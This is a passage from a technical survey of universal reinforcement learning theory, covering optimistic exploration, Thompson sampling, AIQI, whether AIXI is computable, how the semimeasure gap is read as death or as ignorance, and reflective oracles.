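4. If this removes q, return to step 2.

As long as q survives, the agent receives exactly the rewards that q predicted. No policy can earn more than this in μ, because μ is also among the survivors and q has the highest value of them all. If q survives forever, the agent is therefore optimal even if q is false. If a percept refutes q, the set shrinks, which can happen only finitely often. So from some step on, the agent acts optimally at every step. (The discounting must be time consistent, so that q remains the most favourable environment until something refutes it.)

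In the two-button example, where AIXI stopped exploring by step 7, left always gives a reward of 0.5. Right always gives 0 in environment 0, while in environment n it gives 1 from step n on. Suppose the set contains environments 0 to 10. The optimistic agent begins with environment 1, in which right gives 1 immediately. A reward of 0 refutes that environment, and environment 2 becomes the most favourable. The agent keeps pressing right until it gets a reward. If it refutes environments 1 to 10 without getting one, it presses left forever. It uses no prior weights, so it is as certain to find the reward in environment 9 as in environment 2.

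The same method fails on the infinite list. If environment 0 is true, there is always another environment in which pressing right gives a reward at the next step, so the agent presses right forever and gets no reward. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, deal with infinite classes by adding environments gradually, and their error bound depends on how fast they do so.

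### Counting the poor steps

For a finite set, one can also limit the number of poor steps, meaning those with a shortfall of more than ε. With values between 0 and 1, the argument runs as follows:

1. Let ℓ be the number of steps after which the remaining rewards count for only ε, so that γ^ℓ = ε. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, ℓ is about 230.
2. Suppose that q predicts the next ℓ percepts correctly. The agent then earns what q predicted for those steps, and everything later is worth at most ε. Its value in μ is therefore at least q's value minus ε, which is at least V*_μ − ε.
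3. A step can therefore be poor only if a percept refutes q within the next ℓ steps.
4. Each change of favourite accounts for at most ℓ poor steps, and there are fewer such changes than environments.

The number of poor steps is therefore at most

|M| × ln(1/ε) / (1 − γ),

where |M| is the number of environments in the set. For ten environments and the values above, this is about 2,300.

Hutter's password example shows that no agent can improve on this proportional growth in general. Sunehag and Hutter's later paper gives a better bound for environments that combine simpler laws, each of which predicts only part of a percept. Suppose a percept shows ten lamps, and each lamp follows one of two laws of its own. There are 1,024 combinations but only 20 laws. One wrong prediction refutes a law and every combination that contains it, so the bound grows with the number of laws instead of the number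 of combinations.

### Is optimism rational?

An agent that maximises expected reward under a single probability distribution accepts a bet if it would reject the opposite one. Sunehag and Hutter define a less restricted agent, an optimist, which must accept at least one side of every bet but may be willing to take either. They prove that such an agent behaves as if it had a set of probability distributions and accepted any bet that looks good under at least one of them. The infra-Bayesian agent also uses a set of distributions, but it chooses according to the worst case among them.

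Someone could make the optimist lose money for certain by offering it both sides of a bet together for a small fee. Sunehag and Hutter reply that an agent in an unknown environment makes one decision at a time, and that it may learn the outcome of a bet only by accepting it. This is a fair defence of exploring when the agent has many decisions left, but a weaker one when it has few, because it then has little time to use what it learns.

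An optimistic agent also explores more selectively than one that tries whatever is most uncertain. Suppose an agent knows that one option returns between 0.7 and 0.8 and another between 0 and 0.3. Some agents with separate exploration phases would try the second option because its range is wider, although it cannot be the better one. An optimistic agent would ignore the second option, but it would choose an option that returns between 0.2 and 0.85 over the first. An agent that considers all values in each range equally likely would choose the first, since it expects 0.75 from that option and only 0.525 from the other.

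Sunehag and Hutter also explain that an optimistic agent should not remove hypotheses when each one is itself a mixture, like ξ, that gives every history at least some fixed fraction of its true probability. Such a mixture's predictions about the agent's own policy become accurate without any removal, and removing hypotheses would only weaken the guarantees. A hypothesis without this property may make the same false prediction forever, so the agent has to remove it.

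AIXI uses a single mixture of this kind. Sunehag and Hutter prove that AIXI eventually becomes optimal if, from some step on, ξ never underestimates the best achievable value, so that V*_ξ(h) ≥ V*_μ(h). This condition fails when AIXI presses left forever although right would give 1, because ξ puts the best achievable value at 0.5 when it is actually 1. An optimistic agent with several mixtures avoids this failure if, after each history, at least one mixture gives a high enough estimate of that value.

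### A threshold for noisy environments

If environments involve chance, a false one may never give the history probability zero. Sunehag and Hutter therefore choose a threshold z between 0 and 1 and remove environment q as soon as

q(h) < z × (the highest probability that any environment in the original set gives to h).

Suppose a button gives a reward half the time, and a false hypothesis predicts a reward three times in four. If half of the presses give a reward, each pair of presses multiplies the false hypothesis's relative probability by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. With z = 0.01, the agent removes the hypothesis after about 32 presses.

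The agent may also remove the true environment. If each of the first twelve presses happens to be rewarded, the false hypothesis assigns the history about 130 times the probability that the true one does. The true environment then falls below the threshold, and the agent never restores it. A Bayesian agent would only reduce the true environment's weight, and later presses could raise it again.

The risk of discarding the true environment μ is at most z(|M| − 1). If μ is true, the ratio q(h)/μ(h) for each rival q starts at 1 and, on average, never rises. An inequality due to Joseph Doob then implies that the ratio has a chance of at most z of ever reaching 1/z, and adding these chances over all the rivals gives the bound. For ten environments, the bound is 9% if z = 0.01 and 0.9% if z = 0.001. The lower threshold slows learning, since removing the false hypothesis about the button then takes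 about 48 presses.

If the true environment μ survives, every other environment either drops below the threshold or comes to give the same predictions as μ under the agent's policy. The remaining environments then predict the same future reward for the agent, and the argument for deterministic environments also applies here. The shortfall eventually stays below any chosen ε. The method extends to some continuous ranges of environments if the agent also keeps every environment within a shrinking distance of a surviving one.

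### Thompson sampling

In 1933, William Thompson suggested another way to explore when choosing between options with unknown success rates. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) applied it to any countable class of environments, with any positive prior weights. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to the current weights. It follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, which is enough steps to include all but a small fraction of the discounted reward, and then draws again. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a fraction of 1%, a horizon is about 460 steps. The fraction shrinks over time, so the horizons get longer.

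In the example where AIXI pressed left forever, environment B, in which right pays 1, kept its weight of 0.5%. A Thompson sampling agent therefore has the same 0.5% chance of choosing B at each draw. It takes 200 draws on average to choose B, and then the agent presses right and finds out which environment it is in. With horizons of 460 steps, this takes about 92,000 steps on average. The agent redraws only at the end of a horizon, so it may follow a hypothesis for some time after a percept has refuted it.

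Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. The weights eventually settle, and a finite number of environments then hold almost all of the weight. The agent keeps drawing each of these from time to time. If two of them made different predictions under the best policy for one of them, following that policy would keep changing the weights. So once the weights have settled, the environments that the agent still draws must nearly agree about one another's best policies. For a drawn environment ρ, with p_ρ and p_μ the best policies for ρ and μ, this gives

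V_μ(p_μ) ≈ V_ρ(p_μ) ≤ V_ρ(p_ρ) ≈ V_μ(p_ρ).

The policy that the agent follows is therefore nearly as good in μ as the best one, even if ρ is false.

The proof does not establish how fast the agent converges, and the agent is not strongly optimal. In a counterexample, the agent has to keep checking a reward that is two steps away and may unlock at any time. After the first step, it is committed to the second, even though turning back would be better if the reward is still locked. With γ = 0.99, it then falls short of the optimal value by at least about 0.005, and this happens infinitely often. Leike and colleagues left open whether the agent is weakly optimal. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter describe it as weakly optimal in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, but the 2016 proof does not establish this.

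A stronger guarantee is sublinear regret. Regret is the difference between the highest possible expected total reward over m steps, without discounting, and the agent's own. It is sublinear if it becomes negligible compared with m as m grows. This guarantee requires the environment to be recoverable, meaning that an agent that acts as badly as possible for t steps and then switches to the best policy loses less and less, as t grows, compared with one that acted well from the start. The agent's horizon must also grow more slowly than its age.

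Fixed geometric discounting makes recoverability hard to satisfy. If an agent can always get back to a good state in 50 steps, it may still lose almost 40% of its value while recovering with γ = 0.99, however old it is. Leike and colleagues suggest another discounting rule, with weights e^(−√t)/√t, under which the horizon grows roughly like the square root of the agent's age. After a million steps, the agent loses only about 2.5% during the same recovery.

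Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. Suppose one button gives a reward of 0.999, and exactly one of 1,000 others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that always presses the first button gets 1 less than the maximum possible total. Leike and colleagues calculate that Thompson sampling gets about 500 less, because it tries half of the other buttons on average before it finds the right one.

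### Exploring for information

An agent can also choose experiments by how much it expects to learn from them. Aslanides and colleagues describe agents whose only reward is information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about which environment is true. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp combines this with AIXI. It acts as AIXI does unless the information it could gain exceeds a threshold, and then it follows the most informative policy for an effective horizon. BayesExp is weakly optimal if its horizon grows more slowly than its age. It learns about everything in its class, whereas Thompson sampling tests only policies that would be best in some surviving environment. *Exploration Potential* (2016) defines a measure of how thoroughly an agent has explored. Like Thompson sampling, this measure takes reward into account, and the paper derives from it a necessary and sufficient condition for asymptotic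 optimality.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) showed that an agent with a bounded horizon can meet even the strong standard by exploring at random. The agent's probability of exploring tends to zero, yet its predictions over any fixed number of steps become accurate for every possible course of action. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof doesn't apply because it depends on there being a step after which the agent will certainly never make a long enough test.

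### Hypotheses about returns

While all these agents test hypotheses about percepts, AIQI, which Kim and Lee introduced in 2026, tests hypotheses about returns, meaning the discounted reward over the next H steps. The return is rounded down to one of M levels, and each hypothesis gives the probability of each level for a given history and action. AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return, but with a small probability τ it acts at random instead. It has no model of the environment and does not plan ahead.

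Here, a hypothesis loses weight if it assigned the observed return a lower probability than the whole mixture did. If two environment programs predict the same rewards but one gets the colour of a light wrong, AIXI drops that program, whereas the corresponding return hypotheses can be identical. However, a return depends on what the agent does over the next H steps, so a return hypothesis can lose weight because the agent behaved differently from what the hypothesis implied.

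AIQI also has to wait to test a hypothesis, because the return from step t is known only after step t + H − 1. It therefore uses N separate mixtures, where N is at least H. Each mixture predicts the return at only one step in every N, so its previous return is complete before it predicts again.

Kim and Lee prove that for any ε > 0, one can set AIQI's parameters so that its shortfall eventually stays at or below ε with probability 1. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, their conditions allow returns over 917 steps, divided into 10,000 levels, and a random action once in 10,000 steps. Random actions give every short sequence of actions some fixed chance of occurring, so the predictions cannot stay wrong about any of them. Some shortfall can remain because the agent never stops acting at random.

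The theorem requires a grain of truth, meaning that each mixture must include the hypothesis that gives the true probabilities of the returns when AIQI itself acts in μ. This condition is circular because AIQI's actions depend on the mixtures. Kim and Lee meet it with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that can answer questions about programs that use the same device.

AIQI also depends on having produced its own history. If another policy produced it, AIQI learns what each action is worth when that policy chooses the later actions. An action that pays off only with a skilful follow-up will look bad if the earlier policy never followed it up. Kim and Lee show that AIQI can then remain suboptimal even in classes where AIXI would learn to act well.

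### Optimal after ruin

The shortfall compares the agent only with what is still possible after its own history. Suppose the two-button example has a third button that ends all rewards forever. An agent that always presses left, when right would give 1, has a shortfall of 0.5 at every step, so it is not asymptotically optimal by any of the three standards. An agent that presses the third button once is asymptotically optimal by all three, because no policy could earn anything afterwards and its shortfall is zero from then on. Lattimore and Hutter consider this an unavoidable consequence of learning where mistakes can be permanent.

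Meeting the standards also leads agents towards such buttons. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves this for weakly optimal agents in environments that don't already offer near-maximal reward. For any computable policy, any number m, and any situation that keeps recurring and that a program can recognise, the agent will follow the policy for m steps from that situation infinitely often. If it stopped after fewer than n attempts, it would fail to be weakly optimal in an environment that matches the true one until the nth attempt and gives the maximum reward from then on. An agent that keeps reaching the edge of a cliff will therefore eventually try walking off it, however strong the evidence against doing so.

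Leike and colleagues make the same point about traps, which an asymptotically optimal agent must explore because they might contain hidden treasure. An optimistic agent with a finite set of hypotheses enters a trap only if a surviving hypothesis predicts a high enough reward there. A designer can therefore protect the agent by leaving such hypotheses out, but must already know which ones they are.

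Sunehag and Hutter suggest a pessimistic first step, in which the agent rules out every action that would lead to disaster in some environment in its set. The agent then chooses optimistically among the rest. The first step can exclude the best action, and in Hutter's heaven-and-hell example it excludes both actions. In AIXI's class of environments it excludes every action, because each one ends all reward in some environment.

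## 2015 to 2025: environments that may end

Silent programs in AIXI's mixture return no percepts after a certain step, whereas an environment that ends all reward still returns them. As a result, the mixture's probabilities for the next percept can sum to less than one. A predictor can leave this gap without much harm, but an agent adds up rewards over possible futures, so it needs a value for a future that stops partway.

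After history h and action a, the missing probability is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ_e ξ(e | h, a).

Hutter called this number the evidence gap in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* and suggested that its effects may resemble those in Dempster–Shafer theory. That theory lets a reasoner assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. For example, a detective who considers a witness 80% reliable can assign 0.8 to "the thief is left-handed" and the other 0.2 to "the thief is left-handed or right-handed". Hutter repeated the remark in 2003 without developing it, and considered Dempster–Shafer theory partly outdated and partly reducible to ordinary probability. Later authors mostly interpreted the gap as the probability that the environment ends.

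### Two ways to add up rewards

Hutter's step-by-step formula for AIXI multiplies the total reward r_t + … + r_m by the probability of all the percepts up to step m. A future that stops earlier has no percept at step m, so the formula leaves it out, along with any reward the agent received before the stop. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter call this the iterative value. With discounting and no last step, it is

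V_iter(p | h) = (1/Γ_t) × limit, as m grows, of Σ (γ_t r_t + … + γ_m r_m) × ν(e_t … e_m | h, a_t … a_m).

Here ν is any environment, including the mixture ξ, and the sum runs over all percept sequences from step t to step m. The policy p chooses the actions, γ_k is the weight of the reward at step k, and Γ_t is the sum of the weights from step t on. As m goes to infinity, only futures that never end contribute to the sum over percept sequences.

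The recursive value multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching that reward's own step:

V_rec(p | h) = (1/Γ_t) × Σ_(k ≥ t) Σ γ_k r_k × ν(e_t … e_k | h, a_t … a_k).

It is named after an equivalent form, in which the current value is the expected next reward plus the expected value of what follows. Every reward the agent receives counts toward the value, whatever happens later.

Leike and Hutter show the difference with a choice between two actions. Action α gives a reward of 1, and then the environment ends. Action β gives a small reward ε, and then the environment continues forever with rewards of 0. The table gives both values for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001. With this γ, the first reward has 1% of the total weight.

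| First action | Iterative value | Recursive value |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 0.01 |
| β | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

An agent that maximises the iterative value takes β and gets a reward of 0.001 instead of 1, so it does not maximise expected reward.

Discounting does not prevent this, even if the ending is far away. Suppose a policy earns 1 at every step, but the environment has a 90% chance of ending after step 1,000. By then nearly all the discounted reward has arrived, so the recursive value is above 0.9999. The iterative value is only 0.1, because it includes reward only from the 10% of futures in which the environment never ends. The iterative agent would therefore prefer a guaranteed 0.2 per step.

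The two values are equal if the environment is sure to continue forever. They differ for AIXI because ξ includes programs that stop producing output. Leike and Hutter explain that the iterative definition came from adapting minimax search, a method for two-player games, to environments with chance. They take no position on whether a real environment might end, and prefer the recursive value because it is easier to approximate. Leike made it the standard definition in 2016.

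### How far AIXI is from computable

No computer can run AIXI exactly under either definition. The proof resembles the one for Solomonoff's predictor:

1. Suppose that some program computes AIXI's policy. Another program can then simulate it and act as an environment μ that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 forever after the first different action.
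2. This environment has some positive weight w in the mixture. If AIXI acts in μ, nothing ever refutes μ, so its share of the weight never falls below w.
3. A different action would earn the maximum in μ, so AIXI always expects at least w from it.
4. AIXI learns the value of its own policy, which is 0 in μ. At some step it therefore expects less than w from continuing, and must prefer a different action. This contradicts the assumption that it keeps following its own policy.

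AIXI could still be limit computable, meaning that a program's guesses about AIXI's next action eventually settle. Hutter stated in 2000 that it is. Leike and Hutter found that this depends on how value is defined and on whether the agent must find the exact best action. A near-optimal agent, which accepts any action within a fixed margin of the best, avoids the problem of ties between equally good actions.

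| Value | Near-optimal, finite lifetime | Near-optimal, discounting | Exactly optimal, discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Limit computable | Not limit computable for some universal machines; always so with a halting oracle | Limit computable with a stronger oracle |
| Recursive | Limit computable | Limit computable | Limit computable with a halting oracle |

The last column gives upper bounds, and exact versions may be easier than that. The margin can also shrink to zero over time, at any rate that a program can compute.

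When no reward is negative, the recursive value is limit computable. Extending the sum to later steps can only raise it, and a program can approximate each probability from below, as with M, so it can approximate the whole sum from below. The value is this sum divided by the probability of the past percepts, and the estimates of both numbers converge.

The iterative value can fall again as m grows, because an ending at step m removes all the reward earned before it. Finding the value therefore requires knowing whether the environment continues forever. Leike and Hutter base a proof on this, using an environment that can work as follows. It first sends the agent an encoded number n. If the agent then takes α, it gets a reward of 1/2 at every step. If it takes β, it gets a reward of 1 each time program number n prints another symbol, and the environment returns nothing while it waits for the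 next symbol.

The iterative agent should take β only if program n prints infinitely many symbols, and no program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer to that question for every n. Leike and Hutter build a universal mixture that gives this environment enough weight that the better action's value is at least 1/8 higher than the other's. Any agent within 1/9 of the best value would therefore have to choose the better action, and so answer the question correctly.

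For the recursive agent with γ = 0.99, β is better once program n prints 69 symbols, because the first 69 rewards carry just over half the total weight. A computer can first guess α, then run program n and switch to β if the 69th symbol appears, so it changes its guess at most once.

Leike used the recursive value in a limit-computable variant of BayesExp, the agent that follows AIXI unless it expects to gain enough information by exploring. The variant is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including stochastic ones, if its horizon grows slowly enough. A computer could therefore approach an ideal agent with this guarantee, which AIXI lacks.

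### The missing probability as death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If no percept follows an action, the history remains incomplete and the agent never acts again.

Death could also mean entering a state that the agent can never leave. To compare the two ideas, Martin and colleagues take any environment μ and add a new percept with a reward of 0. This percept arrives with probability L_μ(h, a), the probability missing from μ, so that the total is 1, and then repeats forever. The recursive value of every policy stays the same, because the old futures keep their probabilities and rewards and the new ones add only zeros. An agent that maximises this value therefore acts as if death had a reward of 0, even though no program in its mixture explicitly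 represents death.

This fits Hutter's example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out and receives zero reward from then on. The equivalence does not hold for the iterative value, under which an ending also cancels earlier rewards.

The implicit reward of 0 makes the agent's behaviour depend on the scale of the other rewards. Suppose one action earns 0.6 at every step and another ends the environment at once:

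| Rewards | Value of continuing | Value of ending |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| The same rewards minus 1 | −0.4 | 0 |

Subtracting 1 from every reward reverses the agent's choice here, because the reward after death stays at 0. In an environment that never ends, the subtraction would lower all values equally and leave the choice unchanged. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain immediate death if rewards are never negative and another action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes any available action that leads to certain death. A designer could avoid the reversal by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the others.

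Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety mechanism, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They concede that such an agent would itself be dangerous, and that a reasonably safe way for it to end itself would be hard to design.

### Why survivors come to expect safety

An agent that does not know its environment must estimate the risk of death from experience, but it never experiences its own death. Suppose the true environment μ is risky. Its normalised version is

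μ_norm(e | h, a) = μ(e | h, a) / (1 − L_μ(h, a)).

This version keeps the relative probabilities of the percepts but never ends. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent's belief can only move from μ towards μ_norm:

1. When a percept e arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of μ by μ(e | h, a) and the weight of μ_norm by μ(e | h, a) / (1 − L_μ(h, a)). Rescaling does not affect the ratio between the two weights.
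2. The ratio of μ's weight to μ_norm's weight is therefore multiplied by 1 − L_μ(h, a).
3. This factor is never above 1, and it is below 1 whenever the agent has just survived a risk. The ratio therefore never rises, whatever percept arrives.

For example, suppose the chance of death is 1% at every step and the risky environment starts with 1,024 times the weight of the safe one because its program is 10 bits shorter. After about 690 steps the two weights are equal. After 1,000 steps the safe environment has about 23 times the weight of the risky one.

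Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect, because the agent sees only histories in which it is alive. It isn't an error in Bayesian reasoning. If 1,024 of every 1,025 agents faced the risky environment, about 96% of those still alive after 1,000 steps would be in the safe one. But the few survivors in the risky environment would mistakenly be just as confident as the rest that they were in the safe one.

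The effect can make an agent reckless. Suppose a careful action earns 0.5 without risk, while a bold one earns 0.6 but may have a 1% chance of ending the environment before the reward arrives. With γ = 0.99, always being bold is worth about 0.30 if the risk is real and 0.6 if it is not. An agent that gives 70% weight to the hypothesis that there is no risk expects about 0.51 from always being bold, so it prefers that to always being careful. Each step it survives then increases the weight it gives to that hypothesis.

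If the safe version has only 60% of the weight, always being bold is worth about 0.48 and the agent stays careful. The careful action carries no risk, so the factor 1 − L is 1 at every step and the weights never change. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a cliff. An agent that never jumps sees the same percepts whether the fall is deadly or harmless, so it may go on believing that jumping would kill it. AIXI can become certain that it will live forever without concluding that no action could kill it.

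They also prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on its own sequence of actions tends to zero with probability 1, even if the true environment is risky. This is less alarming than it sounds, because an agent that faces a 1% risk at every step has no chance of surviving forever and so never reaches the limit. If the agent has some chance of surviving forever, the true risk also tends to zero along the histories in which it survives. The result about the ratio is more troubling because it holds at every step of a finite life.

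### Utilities for whole histories

Wyeth and Hutter returned to the problem in 2025 because they wanted to give AIXI goals other than collecting reward. *Value Under Ignorance* replaces the sum of rewards with a utility function u, which assigns a number to a whole history. An agent could then value certain observations, or the information it gains, without anyone sending it rewards.

A utility function defined only on infinite histories does not assign a value to a history that ends. Wyeth and Hutter prove that each semimeasure corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability distribution over finite and infinite histories. The probability that a history ends at h is the probability mass the semimeasure loses at h. If this loss is interpreted as the chance of death, one also assigns utilities to the finite histories and takes an ordinary average over all histories.

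Under the ignorance reading, the missing probability at h belongs to continuations of h, but nobody knows which ones. A semimeasure then represents a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing up the missing probability. This is close to Hutter's remark about Dempster–Shafer theory. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post introducing the paper, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified the death reading.

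To get a single number from the set, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For utilities that are never negative, it is

∮ u dν = ∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, with b running from 0 to infinity.

Here ν(u ≥ b) is the guaranteed probability, under ν, that utility is at least b. The formula gives the usual average for an ordinary probability distribution and the lowest average in the set for a semimeasure.

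In the earlier example with four programs, the all-zeros program has a share of 4/6 after 00 and predicts a 0. The switching program has a share of 1/6 and predicts a 1, and the silent program has the remaining 1/6. Suppose the utility is 3 if the next symbol is 0 and 6 if it is 1. Any next symbol gives a utility of at least 3, so that much is certain. Only the switching program guarantees 6, which is 3 more. The integral is therefore 3 × 1 + 3 × 1/6 = 3.5.

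| What happens to the missing 1/6 | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| The sequence ends, with a utility of 0 | 3 |
| It goes to the worst next symbol (Choquet) | 3.5 |
| It is shared out in proportion (normalisation) | 3.6 |

For AIXI with rewards from 0 to 1, the Choquet integral equals the recursive value. The worst continuation has a reward of 0 at every step, as does Martin and colleagues' death state. The two readings therefore lead to the same behaviour whenever rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is possible.

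They come apart in an example that Wyeth and Hutter call the perilous environment. Action 1 earns 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that the environment returns nothing from then on. The reward at step t has weight 2^−t, so the weights add up to 1. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 reaches the reward at step t with probability 2^−t, so its recursive value is

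2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

Under the ignorance reading, the lowest reward the agent could receive after the predictions run out is 1. This adds another 2/3, and the risky policy is worth 4/3. Subtracting 1 from every reward gives a second comparison:

| Reading | Rewards 1 and 2: safe | Rewards 1 and 2: risky | Rewards 0 and 1: safe | Rewards 0 and 1: risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
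| Ignorance | 1 | 4/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

The shift changes which policy is better under the death reading, but under the ignorance reading it lowers both policies' values by exactly 1, because every member of the set is an ordinary probability distribution. The reversal that Martin and colleagues found therefore disappears. With rewards from −1 to 0, an agent that treats the gap as ignorance expects −1 at every step after the predictions end, so it gains nothing by seeking an ending.

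### When an optimal policy exists

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Suppose an agent receives a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button at step t. It should press at some point, but pressing one step later is always better.

Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous. This means that as a history gets longer, the best and worst utilities still possible must converge to the same number. Discounted rewards meet this condition because late rewards have little weight. With finitely many actions and percepts, there is a step after which nothing can change the utility by more than, say, 0.01. A policy can act in only finitely many ways up to that step, so one of these ways comes within 0.01 of the best achievable value. Repeating this with ever smaller margins leads to an optimal policy.

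The Choquet value can also be conveniently computed from u_min(h), the worst utility still possible after the history h. This level never falls as the history gets longer, because each percept can only rule out continuations. The Choquet value is the starting level plus the sum, over histories, of each rise times the probability of reaching it. In the example with 3 and 6, the starting level is 3, and a 1 raises it by 3 with probability 1/6, which again gives 3.5. For discounted rewards that can be 0, each rise is the next discounted reward.

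If the utility is never negative, no term in this sum is negative, so a program can approximate the value from below. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for any continuous utility function that a program can approximate from below, and also for the value of the best policy. The death reading with freely chosen utilities lacks this property because it uses the probability that a history ends exactly at h, which is the probability of reaching h minus the probability of continuing. Better estimates of the probability of continuing can lower the difference again.

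The practical gain is modest because a near-optimal AIXI requires only a limit-computable value, and Leike and Hutter had already provided one for rewards. Approximation from below matters more for AIXItl, whose value estimates must never be too high.

The Choquet value is a sum over histories, so the earlier argument that planning once and replanning agree also applies to it. The argument does not apply to the infra-Bayesian bag example, where the agent was ignorant about both the branch it observed and the branch it didn't.

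### Death or ignorance

Suppose one program in the mixture predicts rewards that add up to 15 over ten steps and then produces no further output. The agent sums rewards over 20 steps without discounting, and no reward can be below 1.

| Treatment | Total reward that the program contributes |
|---|---|
| Iterative value | 0 |
| Death (recursive value) | 15 |
| Ignorance (Choquet integral) | 25 |
| Normalisation | 15, plus whatever the remaining programs predict for the last ten steps |

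The iterative value is the hardest to defend because it discards rewards the agent has already received and is harder to approximate than the recursive value.

The case for interpreting the gap as death is that, for any sequence of death probabilities, there is a semimeasure with exactly those gaps. Meulemans and colleagues also take the gap literally and use semimeasures to describe universes that may halt or fall into an endless loop. But the gap is a poor measure of physical danger, because programs can stop producing output for reasons unrelated to danger. One program in the raven example stopped because it was searching for a description that did not exist. Conversely, a destroyed robot might appear in the theory as an endless run of blank percepts with a reward of 0, with no probability missing.

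Ignorance is a more accurate description of a program that has run out of predictions, but it does not explain why the agent should assume the worst. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge this and suggest that a well-justified form of normalisation might be better. One argument for some pessimism is that an agent cannot steer a future it has no predictions about, so that future will probably turn out worse than one it can plan for. This supports expecting a mediocre outcome, but hardly the worst possible one.

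How one interprets the gap also changes how one should judge the selection effect. If the gap is a real chance of death, the effect makes survivors discount a danger that may still exist. If the gap is ignorance, the effect is ordinary learning. A hypothesis that left some probability unassigned loses weight to one that assigned all of it, just as Solomonoff's predictor drops a program that produces no further output when the next symbol arrives.

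## 2016 to 2026: agents that also predict their own actions

AIXI treats its own actions as inputs, so they are never evidence for or against a hypothesis. Some later agents predict the whole history, including their own actions. Meulemans and colleagues call a hypothesis about the whole history a universe, because it describes the agent together with its surroundings.

Let u be a universe and ρ the weighted mixture of all universes. When the agent takes action a_t after history h, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of u by

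u(a_t | h) / ρ(a_t | h).

When the percept e_t arrives, the rule multiplies the weight by the corresponding ratio for e_t. AIXI's rule uses only this percept ratio. In a universe, the policy predicts the agent's actions, and a single action that differs from the prediction can refute it.

Suppose there are two policies and two environments. The buttons have no effect in either environment, and the table gives the weight of each combination:

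| | Environment A: always pays 0 | Environment B: always pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent presses left | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent presses right | 0.1 | 0.4 |

AIXI would give each environment a weight of 0.5 and have no preference between the buttons. An agent that learns from its own actions expects 0.2 from pressing left and 0.8 from pressing right, because pressing right would rule out the universes in the top row. It therefore presses right, as if its action decided which universe it lives in.

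### AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses

A Bayesian predictor is sure to become accurate if it has a grain of truth, meaning that the true hypothesis has positive prior weight. If AIXI also predicts its own actions, the true hypothesis must describe AIXI. But AIXI is not computable and all its hypotheses are programs, so none of them describes AIXI exactly. The original AIXI has the same problem when its environment contains another AIXI.

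Adding the missing policy to the list doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors repeatedly, and each is sure that the other always plays rock. Both play paper, which neither expected. We can add "always paper" to both lists, with the same weight as "always rock". Paper is still the best opening, since it beats rock and ties with paper. But after the first round each player knows that the other is not playing rock, and both switch to scissors. Their actual policy is "paper, then scissors", which is on neither list, and adding it would change the best reply again.

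The solution is a class of hypotheses that already contains the best replies to beliefs about that class. Such a class would be valuable because, as Meulemans and colleagues recount, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players with a grain of truth come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium in repeated games. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

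### Reflective oracles

A halting oracle can answer questions about ordinary programs, but not about programs that use the oracle. Those would need a stronger oracle, and so on without end. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this regress with the reflective oracle, which can answer questions about programs that use it. Kim and Lee's AIQI relies on the reflective oracle.

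Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, prints 1 with a probability above a given number r. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above r and no if it is below r. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

The random answers prevent a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, because always answering yes would make the program always print 0, and always answering no would make it always print 1. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle's rules allow a random answer in that case.

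The oracle assigns output probabilities even to programs that may never print anything. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 1/2, prints 0 with probability 1/4, and otherwise computes forever. The oracle may split the remaining 1/4 arbitrarily between the two outputs, so it can treat the program's probability of printing 1 as any number from 1/2 to 3/4, as long as its answers are consistent.

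An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions L and R. It writes a program that prints 1 with probability

1/2 + (value of L − value of R) / 2

and asks whether this probability is above 1/2. If the actions are equally good, the answer may be random, and so may the agent's choice. The agent's policy is then itself a program with access to the oracle, and it belongs to the class of hypotheses that the agent considers.

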